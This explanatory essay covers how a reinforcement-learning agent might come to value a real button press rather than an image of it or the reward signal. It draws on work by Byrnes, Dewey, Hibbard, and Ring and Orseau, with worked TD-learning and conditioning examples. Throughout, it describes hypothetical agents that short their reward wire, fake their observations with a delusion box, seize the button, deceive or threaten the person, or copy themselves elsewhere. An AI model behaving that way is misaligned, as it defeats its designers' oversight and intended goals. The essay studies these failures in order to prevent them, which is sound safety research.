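# How a trained agent might come to value a real event rather than its image or its reward signal

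## The button, the video and the wire

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by grading what they do. The program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives a number that grades the result, and adjusts itself so that it tends to earn higher numbers later. In the 2010s, such agents learned to play Atari games and Go at a superhuman level. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of such agents, expects research to return to them after the current focus on large language models.

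Suppose a person rewards an agent by pressing a button on the wall. When the agent does something the person likes, the person presses the button, and a wire carries a current that reaches the agent's learning algorithm as reward. The agent can see the button through a camera. After enough training, the agent behaves as though something in these episodes were worth pursuing, but it is not obvious what. It might be the button going down, the sight of a button going down, which a recording would supply just as well, or the current, which the agent could get without the button by opening the wall. In ordinary training, the press, the image and the current always occur together, so an agent that pursued any one of them could behave in the same way. They occur separately only later, when a screen shows a recording of the press or the agent gets a tool to open the wall.

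Saying that an agent "wants" the press means roughly that it favours plans it expects to end in a press, whether or not it has feelings.

### Reward, value and planning

The reward signal is the number that reaches the learning algorithm and changes what the agent has learned. The reward function is the rule or device that produces this number. It is code in most research, but in the example it is the button with the wire behind it. In *Self-dialogue*, Byrnes calls reward functions like the button "behaviorist", meaning that they depend only on the agent's visible behaviour and the state of the world. A reward for curiosity is not behaviorist, because it depends on what the agent already knows.

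A reward function grades what has already happened, so an agent that plans ahead needs two more learned parts to evaluate what might happen. Its world model represents how things are and predicts what its actions would cause. Its value function estimates how good a situation or a plan is. Suppose the agent considers tidying the workshop. The world model predicts a tidy workshop, a pleased person and a hand moving towards the button. The value function rates this prospect well above sitting still, so the agent starts tidying. The reward signal arrives only afterwards, and the learning algorithm then adjusts the estimate to bring it closer to the actual reward.

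So the agent does not consult the reward function when it chooses an action. Byrnes emphasizes this in his main essay on the subject, *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). Training shapes the value function into an approximation of the reward function, but the approximation is only as good as the agent's experience, and in an unfamiliar situation the two can differ. When they do, the agent acts on the value function. Training corrects the value function only after the agent acts, which is too late for some actions. If the agent has copied itself onto an outside computer or rewritten the reward function, a lower estimate next time will not undo that.

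Byrnes is considering an agent that gets all or nearly all of its tendencies from reinforcement learning and keeps learning while it acts. A large language model first acquires most of its tendencies by learning to predict human text, so applying conclusions about the button to such models needs further argument.

### The order of events

In a rewarded episode, the agent finishes a task. The person looks at the result, decides it deserves a reward and pushes the button. The button closes a circuit, and current runs through the wire. The reward signal arrives, and the value function changes.

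```
task done → person decides → press → wire signal → reward signal → value function changes
                               |
                               └──→ image
```

A press produces the image when light from the moving button reaches the camera, but nothing that happens in the camera affects the wire. If someone covers the lens, a press still produces reward, and if someone plays the agent a recording of a press, no reward follows, however good the recording is. The wire signal lies between the press and the reward, and every reward the agent has ever received came through it. If someone cuts the wire, presses no longer produce reward. If someone runs a current through the wire by other means, the reward arrives although nobody has touched the button.

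An agent can therefore fail to value the button press itself in two ways. It can value anything that looks like a press, including a video of one, or it can value the current in the wire that triggers the reward. Further training can correct the first mistake, because the agent gets no reward for the recording and lowers its estimate of recordings. The second mistake is much harder to correct, because once the agent shorts the wire, it receives full reward and raises its estimate of doing so, and further training can only strengthen the mistake.

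The finished task and the person's decision come before the button press, so they also come before every reward, or nearly every reward if the person is sometimes careless. An agent might come to value either of them, and most designers would be glad if it did.

### Where the question arose

The example comes from an exchange in 2025. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, had proposed in a book chapter, "Welcome to the Era of Experience", that a new generation of agents would reach superhuman ability mainly by learning from their own experience. For the reward these agents need, they pointed to the many quantities the world already lets us measure, such as exam results, profit and energy consumption, and suggested that a neural network could select and combine these to suit a user's goal. If a user wanted to get fitter, the agent's reward might depend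 on their heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user would also report how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the mixture over time in response. The chapter describes this as optimization on two levels, with the user's feedback on top and the measured quantities underneath, and presents it as one of several approaches that might work.

In his reply, Byrnes agrees with the forecast about agents but rejects the plan for steering them. An agent with the fitness reward could raise the step count by attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker, and an agent rewarded for a Spanish exam result could bribe or threaten the examiner. Adding the user's feedback to the reward gives the agent a reason to force the user to give good feedback. Byrnes also argues that a clever method for choosing among reward functions is of little use if all the available ones lead to bad behaviour. Silver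 had said in a podcast that he did not claim to have the answers and that an enormous amount of research remained, but Byrnes complains that nothing in the sketch points towards an answer. He traces knowledge of the sketch's flaws back to a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey, "Learning What to Value".

A commenter on the essay wrote that a mathematician would probably refuse a drug that gave the feeling of having proved the Riemann hypothesis, an open conjecture in number theory. The commenter reasoned that people are some combination of reinforcement learning, imitation and the like, with nothing magical added, so some such combination must be able to produce this refusal, and asked which one. A later comment restated the problem as how an agent could learn to choose futures by what will actually happen in them, when its feelings might be identical in either case. Byrnes answered with the example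 of a big red button on a wall. He wrote that an agent that got reward from the button would probably end up wanting the button pressed, and would not necessarily want to break open the wall and short the wire.

The commenter thought this "awfully delicate" and described the agent at three levels of intelligence. A very unintelligent agent enjoys videos of the button because they give it the same sensory experiences as the real thing. A somewhat smarter agent, the kind designers would find useful, cares about the actual press. A slightly smarter one starts to realize that a wire runs from the button to its own reward circuit. The commenter did not know whether anyone could engineer an agent to stay at the middle level, and guessed that humans came to care about real outcomes in a different way, with evolution doing the learning beforehand and leaving people with the result. The commenter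 suggested that designers might therefore also need to do a good deal of learning outside the agent, an idea the commenter had tentatively proposed in an earlier version.

Byrnes disagrees because understanding the wire is not enough to make an agent want the current. Until the agent has tried the current, he argues, it judges the plan with a value function that formed around pressing the button. He also thinks that learning within a single lifetime can explain why some people refuse drugs, with evolution supplying much of the reward function they learn from.

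### Wireheading and its neighbours

Wireheading means getting the reward signal directly, without the event that the signal is meant to indicate. The agent that breaks open the wall and shorts the wire is wireheading.

Specification gaming is a wider term that covers any case in which an agent earns high reward through behaviour the designer did not want. Byrnes's usual example is an agent that played the boat-racing game Coast Runners and piled up points by spinning in circles, on fire, when the designers had wanted it to follow the course. The score rewarded the wrong behaviour, but nobody had tampered with it. An agent that took the button away from the person and pressed it all day would also be gaming the specification, even if it never learned that there was a wire.

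Goal misgeneralization happens when an agent learns a goal that matched the reward in training but differs from it in new situations. Byrnes thinks the clearest examples are human. Many people avoid a highly addictive drug because they do not want to become addicted, even though taking it would trigger the brain's own reward function. Some people who are already addicted take disulfiram (for alcohol) or naltrexone (for opioids), which Byrnes interprets as editing the reward function to match the value function. He assumes that the brain runs on something like reinforcement learning. The commenter instead concluded from people's refusal of cocaine that reinforcement learning within a lifetime does not fully explain human behavior.

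The reward function in the example gives the same reward whether the button is pressed or the wire is shorted. An agent that cares about the press and leaves the wire alone has therefore learned a goal that departs from the reward, and Byrnes accepts that this counts as goal misgeneralization under the definition. A designer who wants the agent to care about real presses is hoping for a convenient mismatch between value and reward, but nothing in the definition ensures that mismatches will be convenient. Refusing the drug is good sense to the person who refuses it, but an agent that overrides its reward function has become harder for the programmer who wrote that function to predict.

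### What the press stands for

Designers want the workshop tidy, or the user fit and able to speak Spanish, or people in general to fare well, and the button press is a stand-in for these outcomes. In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes describes how this might work in practice. The programmers connect the reward function to a physical button on a wall. A few presses make the agent want more, much as a few doses of an addictive drug would in a person or an animal. The programmers then offer the agent a press in return for doing a job.

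This arrangement is something like wages. The agent does the job to get the button pressed, and any other way of getting it pressed would serve it equally well. It could persuade the person that an unfinished job is finished, threaten the person, or take the button. Byrnes expects that an agent with this reward would seize control of the button if it got the chance. Even without being deceived or threatened, the person will sometimes press the button for the wrong reasons, say because a plan sounded impressive, and regret it when the plan fails.

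So there is one gap between what designers care about and the press, and another between the press and the signal in the wire. The second gap is easier to study. A press is a physical event with a definite time and place, any bystander can check whether it happened, and whoever built the apparatus knows exactly how it connects to the reward. A person's welfare has none of these advantages. It isn't achieved at any single moment, and the agent can observe only signs of it, such as what people say and how they look. If designers could not use reward learning to make an agent value the press rather than its image or the current in the wire, they would have little reason to expect it to make an agent value welfare rather than smiling faces. But success with the press would not close the first gap, because an agent that wants the button pressed has a reason to take it from the person who holds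 it.

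## What it means to value the press itself

An agent values the button press for its own sake if it would choose a press over no press even when the choice made no difference to the image or the wire signal. We cannot tell from ordinary training whether an agent does this, because the press, the image and the wire signal always occur together there.

The definition doesn't depend on how the agent acquired its preference. No doubt the press first mattered because reward followed it, but an agent can come to pursue a means directly. Byrnes describes taking his phone out of his pocket to check Twitter, and after a while reaching for it with no idea why. He doubts that there is any deep distinction between means and ends in the brain's algorithms. For the button, then, the test is whether the agent would still pursue a press that brought no reward.

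The agent also has to know what it is choosing. If it mistakes a recording for a live view, we can't infer its values from its choice. The options' other consequences also have to be equal, since an agent that values presses might choose to watch a video if that led to a real press afterwards.

### Four tests

Suppose the agent can take or leave each of the following once, for a little effort, knowing exactly what it would get. The designers have switched off learning for this test. Otherwise, a press without reward would lower the agent's estimate of the value of presses, and an agent that foresaw this might refuse one press now so that it would keep pursuing presses later.

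| What the agent can have | Agent that values the press | Agent that values the image | Agent that values the wire signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A convincing video of a press, with no press | leaves it | takes it | leaves it |
| A press with the camera covered | takes it | leaves it | takes it |
| A shorted wire, with no press | leaves it | leaves it | takes it |
| A press in full view, with the wire cut | takes it | takes it | leaves it |

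The video and the shorted wire are enough to tell these three wants apart, but an agent could also want a mixture of them. It might want to see the button really go down. Neither a recording nor an unseen press would satisfy it, so only the covered camera would distinguish it from an agent that values the press itself. Another agent might want presses that send a current, because every press in its experience has sent one, and only the cut wire would reveal the difference. Whether pressing a disconnected button still counts as a press depends partly on the agent's concept of a press, as it does with replaced or copied buttons.

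An agent may also have no settled preference between a press and the sight of one. Byrnes holds that an agent can like or dislike only what its world model already has a concept for, so an agent that has never distinguished the two cannot prefer either. He mentions a survey by Spencer Greenberg in which some people, but not all, cared that beautiful things exist, even deep underground where nobody would ever see them. He finds it most interesting that some people, when asked, will say they don't know and have never thought about it. An agent that encounters the covered camera for the first time could be in the same position, and its choice would then form a preference as much as reveal one.

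### Three kinds of agent

The table describes behaviour, and theorists have also described idealized agents that would behave in these ways. Such an agent acts and receives an observation at each step, and its history *h* is the record of its actions and observations so far. It predicts the histories *h′* that could follow an action *a*, scores each with a utility function *u*, and picks the action with the highest total:

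```
value of a  =  Σ  P(h′ | h, a) · w(h′) · u(h′)
```

The sum runs over the possible later histories, assuming that the agent goes on choosing well. *P* is the probability the agent gives to each history, and the weight *w* fixes how much it counts moments near or far in the future. All three agents below share this rule and differ in *u*:

```
reward maximizer            u(h) = r_t
observation-utility agent   u(h) = g(o_1, ..., o_t)
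state-utility agent         u(h) = Σ  P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)
```

For the reward maximizer, the utility of a moment *t* is the reward *r* that arrives at that moment. An agent trained with reward isn't necessarily a reward maximizer, because the formula describes what an agent plans for, and a trained agent plans with a learned value function that might resemble any of the three.

The observation-utility agent comes from Dewey's "Learning What to Value". Dewey objected that a reward-maximizing agent's goal does not match human goals, and considered replacing the reward with a utility function that scores the agent's predicted interactions with the world. In the simplest version, a fixed function *g* returns 1 if the observations *o* contain, say, a button going down. Dewey also proposed agents that start out unsure which utility function is right and learn about it from evidence, provided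 that the designers specify what counts as evidence.

The state-utility agent comes from Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*. Hibbard's starting point was his dogs, which were out of sight as he wrote. He believed that they were resting in the kitchen, and he judged that they were reasonably happy. Their happiness was one of his motives, and he was assessing it from his mental picture of the house, since he could neither see nor hear them. In the formula, *q* is the agent's learned model of its environment, and *z* is a possible history of the things in that model, including things the agent has not observed. The agent works out how probable each *z* is, given everything it has done and seen, and averages the utilities. If all that counts is whether the button went down, the sum shrinks to a single term:

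```
u(h)  =  P(the button went down | h, q)
```

In the four tests, the reward maximizer chooses like the agent that values the wire signal. An observation-utility agent whose *g* detects pictures of presses chooses like the agent that values the image, and the state-utility agent chooses like the agent that values the press. The reward maximizer and the agent that values the wire signal would differ, though, over a device that wrote the reward number straight into an agent's memory. The reward maximizer would want the device, but an agent that valued the current itself would have no use for it, because a current in a wire is an event in the world.

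*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* classifies agents in a similar way, by whether they assign utility to states of the environment, to their own internal states or to their observations. Many toy agents could belong to more than one class, because in their simple worlds each observation corresponds to exactly one state. Much the same is true of the agent in the workshop until somebody produces a recording.

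### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) gave agents like these a device they called the delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent's senses. At first the box passes every observation through unchanged, but the agent can program it to replace any observation with any other. Ring and Orseau meant it as an abstraction of something they thought likely in practice, since a capable agent in the real world will have a great deal of control over its immediate surroundings, including its own inputs.

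In their setting the reward is part of the observation, so a reward maximizer can have the box write the highest possible reward, 1, at every step. It may not be sure that the box exists. Let *p* be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and *r̄* the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth more than *p*. Leaving it alone is worth less than 1 − *p*(1 − *r̄*), even if the agent assumes that a world without a box would pay full reward. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, once

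```
p  >  1 / (2 − r̄)
```

If honest work brings an average reward of 0.5, the threshold is two thirds. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become sufficiently confident, so the reward maximizer ends up using the box.

An observation-utility agent also uses the box. Ring and Orseau's version has a goal it can reach only once, and each step of delay halves the value of reaching it. The agent programs the box to display the shortest series of observations that satisfies the goal. If the fake takes one step and the real thing takes five, the fake has the higher expected value once the agent gives the box more than a 1/16 chance of working.

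With the delusion box, the reward maximizer alters only its reward and can still watch the world, while the observation-utility agent has to overwrite what it sees and so can no longer watch it. Either could still do harm. Ring and Orseau also considered a world that could rewrite the agent's program, and argued that under reasonable conditions a reward maximizer with a delusion box would then behave exactly like an agent whose only aim was to survive. Their knowledge-seeking agent did avoid using the box constantly, because it learns nothing from inputs it has written itself. It would be little help in the workshop, though, since it has no particular interest in the button.

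Dewey's replacement of reward with a fixed utility still removes the incentive to tamper with the reward signal. Suppose the observation-utility agent considers opening the wall and shorting the wire. It predicts that it would see broken plaster, a sparking wire and a motionless button, and *g* gives that view a low score. The agent may know that a large reward would follow, but reward isn't part of its utility function, so it has no motive to touch the wire.

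An agent that scores outcomes only by its observations has every motive to play its camera a recording of the button being pressed. Its scoring function must give two histories the same score if their observations are the same, whatever happened in the world. Greater intelligence doesn't help, because the agent can know that the button never moved and still prefer the recording. A better understanding of its camera would only help it make a more convincing one.

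Numbers make the contrast with the state-utility agent plainer. Suppose that tidying the workshop leads to a press four times in five, and that if the agent does nothing the person presses the button anyway one time in twenty. The agent could tidy, or it could have the box show a press. The observation-utility agent scores tidying at 0.8 and the fake at 1. The state-utility agent also scores tidying at 0.8, but it knows that it has programmed the box, and that the picture of a press will appear whether or not there is one:

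```
P(press | picture, box on)  =  (0.05 × 1) / (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 1)  =  0.05
```

The picture is no evidence of anything, so the fake is worth 0.05 and the agent tidies.

This calculation depends on the agent's record of its own actions. Without a record of having switched on the box, the picture would be good evidence of a press, and Hibbard stresses that a utility function of this kind must use actions as well as observations. After the agent averages over the hidden states, the result is still a function of its history. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) restates the idea and adds that this function must depend on the whole history because the model does. The problem is therefore specific to utility functions that use only observations, and a function of full histories, such as Dewey's framework allows, need not have it.

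Hibbard worked through two small artificial worlds. In the simpler one, the agent directly observes a variable that is either true or false. The variable keeps its value for four steps, then takes a new one at random. The agent earns 1 whenever it correctly predicts the next value. By watching, it can be certain of three values out of four and has to guess the fourth, so it averages 0.875. If it keeps overriding its own observations, it loses track of the variable and its average falls to 0.5, so it leaves the override off.

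Hibbard acknowledges that these examples are not a proof about a broad class of agents. In both worlds, the agent cannot influence the variable it cares about and earns utility only for matching it. The examples therefore show a motive to keep watching, but the agent in the workshop also needs a motive to make something happen. Hibbard adds that in a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would gain nothing from further observation, so it would have no reason of this kind to keep its view clear. An agent that values real presses need not dislike recordings of presses, but it must not count the recordings as real ones.

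### What the model has to get right

A state-utility agent needs a model that separates the press from the picture of it. Hibbard's other example shows how an agent could learn such a model. Three variables in the environment cycle through seven configurations, and the agent can observe only two of the variables. When it overrides its view for a few steps and then stops, it usually finds that the cycle continued uninterrupted. The simplest model that fits this record therefore includes variables distinct from what the agent sees. An agent in the workshop could make a similar inference if it covered its camera and rewards kept arriving.

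The utility function then has to find the right variable in the agent's model. The designers write the function before the agent has learned that model, so they cannot name a part of it. They have to supply a description, which Hibbard says might consist of text, pictures, sounds or tables of numbers, and the agent looks for something in its learned model that fits. To match "John Smith is healthy", the agent would have to recognize both John Smith and health. If nothing fits, or several things do, the agent may fail, or it may keep learning to try to find a match. Hibbard concedes that the method cannot work if the designers know nothing about the agent's environment, but he expects them to know enough about the physical world.

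Hibbard assumes that some algorithm can match the designers' description to the right part of the agent's model, but he leaves out the details, which are most of the problem in the button case. Suppose the designers describe a press with a hundred pictures of a button going down. In the agent's model, those pictures fit the press, but they fit the image at least as well. An agent that came to value the image would still have a utility function over inferred states, as Hibbard recommends, but it would be inferring whether its camera was showing the right picture. Hibbard's formula therefore allows an agent to value the press but doesn't ensure that it will value the press rather than the image.

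John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* describes a more general difficulty. Wentworth wants other people to be happy, not just to look happy to him. Yet happiness, like a button press, is a high-level object in somebody's model of the world, and such objects may not exist at all. To say that his values had actually been satisfied, he would need an account of what the parts of his model point to in the real world. Hibbard's formula also lacks such an account. It scores a variable inside the agent's model, which amounts to valuing the press only to the extent that the variable matches the state of the actual button.

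The agent's model won't always match the world. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, accepts that model-based utility functions need an accurate model, but replies that an agent with a bad model has more basic problems than wireheading. He gives the example that if he models a pistol on the table as a hair dryer, he may shoot himself in the head trying to dry his hair.

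An agent that values the press itself will play a recording if it mistakes the recording for a live view, but it will stop if someone explains how the recording works. An agent that values the image will play the recording even after the explanation. So telling the agent the truth and offering the choice again is one way to distinguish a mistaken belief from an unwanted value.

Some errors are harder to classify because the agent isn't wrong about any fact. A commenter on Byrnes's *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* imagined someone who wants a moon and accepts a piece of paper as one. That person would see a proposal to care only about real moons as a bad deal, since it lowers the chance of having what they now call a moon. Likewise, an agent whose concept of a press had stretched to include recordings would have no reason to welcome a narrower concept. It would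 model the recording correctly and still value it as a press.

The same conservatism is also useful. Hibbard proves, under some assumptions, that his agent would not replace its utility function with one that was easier to satisfy, because it would judge the replacement by the function it already had. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt et al., 2016) found that the possibility of self-modification is harmless only if the agent anticipates the results and evaluates them with its current utility function.

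### What will happen and what one will feel

The commenter who proposed the three levels of intelligence described two buttons to show how two futures could differ and still feel the same. One makes a rabbit disappear and then gives whoever pressed it an amnesia pill. The other does the same, except that the rabbit disappears painfully.

If the pill works at once, the person will feel the same afterward whichever button they press. Someone who compared only those feelings would have no reason to prefer either button, and a reward maximizer whose reward depended on them would get the same reward from both. Yet it is easy to imagine a person caring which one they pressed. A state-utility agent that gives weight to the rabbit's pain can also care, because what happens to the rabbit depends on the button. Robert Nozick's experience machine thought experiment poses a related choice about a whole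 life.

We can combine two of the tests above into something similar by covering the camera, cutting the wire, and then letting the agent spend a little effort to have the button pressed. No picture will appear and no current will flow, so an agent that values the image or the wire signal has nothing to gain, and only an agent that values the press would make the effort.

Byrnes answers the rabbit case by arguing that people generally act on an idea if it seems good enough when it comes to mind, rather than adding up their future rewards. When someone thinks of going to the candy store, they also think of eating candy, which appeals to them at that moment because it has led to reward in the past. That appeal is enough to make them go. They may also predict how they will feel when they get there, but Byrnes treats this prediction as optional, one more thing that can make an idea seem good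 or bad. On this account, the thought of the second button includes the thought of a rabbit in pain, which seems bad now, and the amnesia pill cannot change that because nobody has taken it yet.

In a sense, the person is still choosing by feelings, but these are present feelings about what the plan contains. If the person merely wanted to be rid of an unpleasant thought, they could think about something else and press either button. The agent's value function plays the same role as these feelings. It can give a high rating to a press that the agent will never see and that will bring no reward, but only if the thought of the button going down is itself appealing, rather than the thought of watching it or getting the reward.

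## How reward learning attaches value to one event among several

Reward arrives at the end of an episode, but an agent that plans needs value estimates for everything before it. Temporal-difference learning provides them by correcting each estimate using the reward received and the next estimate. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) credits the method to Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who introduced it in the 1980s, and describes it as an extension of an older rule about how animals learn.

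Suppose the agent is in situation *s*, receives the reward *r* and moves on to situation *s′*. It then makes this correction:

```
δ     =  r + γ · V(s′) − V(s)
V(s)  ←  V(s) + α · δ
```

Here *V* is the value estimate and δ is the prediction error, the difference between what the agent expected and what it found after one more step. The discount γ makes distant rewards count for less than near ones. The learning rate α is the fraction of the error that the agent corrects in each update.

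### Value spreading backwards

The workshop example has four events: the agent finishes the task, the person decides, the button goes down, and the wire carries a current. The agent then receives a reward of 1, and the episode ends. Every value estimate starts at 0, the discount factor is 0.9, and the learning rate is 0.5.

In the first episode, the first three estimates stay at 0, because no reward has arrived yet and the next estimate is also 0. The wire signal is followed by a reward of 1, so its error is 1 and its estimate rises to 0.5. In the second episode, the press is followed by the wire signal, whose estimate is now 0.5. The error at the press is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the estimate for the press rises by half of that.

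| After episode | Task finished | Person decides | Press | Wire signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Many | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 |

In the end each estimate is 0.9 times the next one, and the errors are all zero. Every event in the chain, including the finished task, has gained value.

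This version moves value back by only one event per episode. A common extension adds a setting, λ, that controls how far back credit reaches. At λ = 0 only the previous situation gets credit, as *Reinforcement Learning and its Connections with Neuroscience and Psychology* (2020) explains, while at λ = 1 all the earlier steps do, in amounts that shrink with the discount. With λ = 1, the first episode would leave the four events at about 0.36, 0.41, 0.45 and 0.50, so a single press would already have given a finished task some value.

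The press gets a lower value than the wire signal only because the example counts each event as a full step. In a real wall, the wire signal and the image both follow the press almost instantly, so timing gives the agent almost no reason to value any one of the three above the others.

### Sharing the error

The agent has to divide the value of that moment among the moment's features. Suppose it gives each feature a weight and estimates the moment's value by adding the weights of the features present. For each feature, *x* is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent.

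```
V    =  w_press · x_press + w_image · x_image + w_wire · x_wire
δ    =  r − V
w_i  ←  w_i + α · δ · x_i
```

This is the delta rule, which Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed in 1972 as a model of animal conditioning. All the features present share one error, so what the agent learns about one feature depends on what it already expects from the others. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) equates the rule with temporal-difference learning at a discount of 0, and *Learning and Sequential Decision Making* (1990) likens it to a signal-processing algorithm.

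In ordinary presses, the press, the image and the wire signal always occur together. Suppose the reward is 1, the weights start at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1. After the first press, the error is 1 and each weight rises to 0.1. The weights now add up to a prediction of 0.3, so the error after the second press is 0.7 and each weight rises to 0.17. The weights keep rising together until each is 1/3 and they add up to 1. An agent with these weights would take every option in the four tests, including the video and the shorted wire, because each option contains at least one feature that it values.

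If training also includes recordings of presses, which bring no reward, the agent sees the image alone, expects a reward of 1/3, gets nothing and lowers the image's weight. At the next real press, the three weights add up to less than 1, so the agent raises all of them a little. As this repeats, the image's weight falls to 0. The weights of the press and the wire signal always rise together, so they end at 1/2 each.

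The final case keeps the recordings and adds trials in which someone shorts the wire. In these trials, reward arrives with the wire signal alone, so the signal's weight climbs towards 1. Real presses then bring less reward than the agent expects, because the weights of the press and the wire signal add up to more than 1. The press's weight therefore falls until it reaches 0.

| What the agent experiences | Press | Image | Wire signal |
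|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary presses | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| The same, with unrewarded recordings | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| The same, with rewarded shorts as well | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Experience that exposes the video as a fake tends to make the agent value the press, but if the press and the wire signal are then separated, the agent tends to value the wire signal instead. A loose connection would have the same effect as a deliberate short, since a visible press that brings no reward also drives the weight of the press to 0. To move value from the wire signal to the press, the agent would need to see a current without a reward or a reward without a current, and the apparatus produces neither as long as the reward depends only on the current.

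A capable agent is very unlikely to store its values as three numbers. Still, any learner that fits its rewards closely must come to expect no reward from a recording and full reward from a shorted wire once it has experienced both. Until it also experiences a press with the wire cut, the reward it expects from one may depend on how it generalizes.

### Blocking and overshadowing

The agent in this example could recognize the wire signal from the start. If it knew nothing about the wire, ordinary presses would give the press and the image weights of 1/2 each, and recordings would then move the press to 1 and the image to 0. If the agent later learned what is behind the wall, the press would already predict the whole reward. No prediction error would remain to change the wire signal's weight, so it would stay at 0 however often the signal and the press occurred together.

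Leon Kamin found this effect in rats in the 1960s and called it blocking. He first paired a white noise with an electric shock until the rats feared the noise. Then he presented the noise and a light together, followed by the shock. The light now predicted the shock perfectly, but the rats showed little or no fear of it when it came on alone. *Selectivity in associative learning* lists later demonstrations with food, with tastes, in spatial learning and in people's judgments about causes.

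Blocking is evidence that animals learn from something like an error shared among cues, since a learner that only counted how often things occur together would not show it. *Attention as Conditioning* (2025) gives exact results for linear transformers, a simplified relative of the networks behind language models. An update rule that strengthens whatever occurs together produces no blocking. Under the delta rule, a fraction (1 − α)ⁿ of the error remains after *n* pairings of the first cue with the outcome, where α is the learning rate, and a cue added later can share only that remainder. After eight pairings, 43% of the error remains at a learning rate of 0.1, and less than half a percent at 0.5.

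So the protection grows with the number of presses the agent experiences before it learns about the wire. Animals show a similar pattern. In *The effect of the amount of blocking cue training on blocking*, mice needed prolonged training before a visual cue could block another one, even though they had responded fully to the first cue much earlier. Some psychologists doubt that blocking is as dependable as textbooks suggest, because Maes and colleagues failed to replicate it 15 times. Seraganian (2022), in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, objects that those experiments distorted the procedure, with problems in the choice of stimuli, the repeated tests and the reliance on a single control.

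Nicholas Mackintosh proposed a rival explanation of blocking, in which animals learn to stop attending to redundant cues. *PALMS* (2026), which presents software for simulating such models, compares it with the Rescorla–Wagner account and notes that blocking tends to be weaker for conspicuous cues. On either explanation, a wire that sparks in plain view would be harder to block than one inside a wall. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, blocking also weakens if the experimenter changes the amount of reward or its sensory properties, because animals then resume learning about the added cue.

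Blocking keeps the value on the press only as long as the wire signal never occurs without a press. An agent might start with a weight of 1 on the press, a weight of 0 on the wire signal, and a learning rate of 0.2. If the wire is shorted once, the agent expects 0 and gets a reward of 1, so the wire signal's weight rises to 0.2. On the next real press, the agent expects 1.2 and gets 1, so the press's weight falls to 0.96. If both kinds of trial continue, the wire signal ends up with all the weight. Whether the agent would ever choose to short the wire depends on how it rates that plan before trying it.

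Salience matters even when all the features are new. Pavlov reported that when two stimuli occur together before food, the more noticeable one comes to drive most of the response, an effect known as overshadowing. In the network simulations of *Stimulus-to-Stimulus Learning in RNNs with Cortical Inductive Biases* (2024), each of two cues came to predict less value than it would have alone. Their predictions added up to the full value, with the larger share coming from the more salient cue.

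The delta rule reproduces this if each feature has its own learning rate. If the rate is 0.2 for the press and the image and 0.05 for the hidden wire signal, ordinary presses leave their weights at 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9 respectively. Unrewarded recordings then change the weights to 0.8 for the press, 0 for the image and 0.2 for the wire signal. A designer who wants the agent to value the press therefore has good reason to make the press easy to see and keep the wire hidden in the wall.

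The evidence that these formulas describe the brain is weaker than the evidence that they describe behaviour. Dopamine neurons often respond much as a prediction error should. Dudhabhate and Costa report that 55 to 80% of those in the original monkey recordings did so, and that artificially stimulating dopamine neurons let rats learn about a blocked cue. But *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* describes three rat experiments in which stimulation linked the preceding cues to the events that followed, whether or not those events were rewarding, and gave the cues no value. Dudhabhate and Costa think the field may be about to either substantially improve the temporal-difference account of dopamine or abandon it.

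### Byrnes's conditions for wanting the press

Byrnes thinks that, with careful setup, designers could reliably make the kind of agent he has in mind want the button to be pressed. They would have to actually reward it several times, because hearing about the button, like hearing about a drug, would not change its value function.

The agent must also see each button press, perhaps through a video feed, so that a recognizable event comes reliably and immediately before each reward. It should already understand the world fairly well, for example from training in a closed environment with YouTube videos. Any other reward, such as one for curiosity, should be much weaker than the button's. Designers could even switch the other rewards off and reset the value function to zero beforehand. Byrnes adds that they should build a record of pressing the button when they said they would, though this is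 to make the agent trust their offers of a press in return for work.

He does not think the agent would need millions of presses. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself Go, does need rewards on that scale, but he regards this as a limitation of AlphaZero and not of reinforcement learning in general. A person can eat one delicious meal at a restaurant and then plan to return, booking a table and working out which bus to take during roadworks. The reward only has to change how much the person values the meal, because their world model already covers booking tables and taking buses.

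The delta rule explains most of these conditions. Without actual rewards there are no errors to learn from, and a visible press just before the reward is assigned a large share of each error. But the video feed shows the agent an image of every press, so the agent's prior world model, not visibility alone, must favour the press over the image. An agent that has watched thousands of videos probably distinguishes an event from footage of it, and can treat the two as separate features.

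An agent that understands buttons well enough to recognize a press probably also knows that they have wires behind them. The wire signal could therefore be among its features from the first reward, in which case blocking would not apply. Only the obscurity of the current would then favor valuing the press over the signal. Byrnes expects that the agent would probably not want reward for its own sake in this arrangement, but he says the matter is complicated and does not rule it out.

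He calls this alignment on "easy mode" compared with a target like helpfulness, partly because he assumes good security will keep the agent from seizing the button or manipulating the person.

### Unrewarded buttons

A commenter on *Reward button alignment* doubted that the agent would keep wanting the button press itself. People addicted to a drug sometimes wish they didn't want it, and sometimes look for a better one. The commenter could imagine an agent pursuing the internal state that followed a press, or some odd generalization of whatever it tended to think about when the button was pressed.

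Byrnes attributes the wish to be rid of a drug to the other things people want, so removing those competing drives would remove the wish. He takes the search for a better drug more seriously and treats it as a case of generalization. The agent might want other red buttons to go down, but it would get no reward from pressing them. He expects it to learn after a few attempts that nothing is satisfying unless someone presses the real button.

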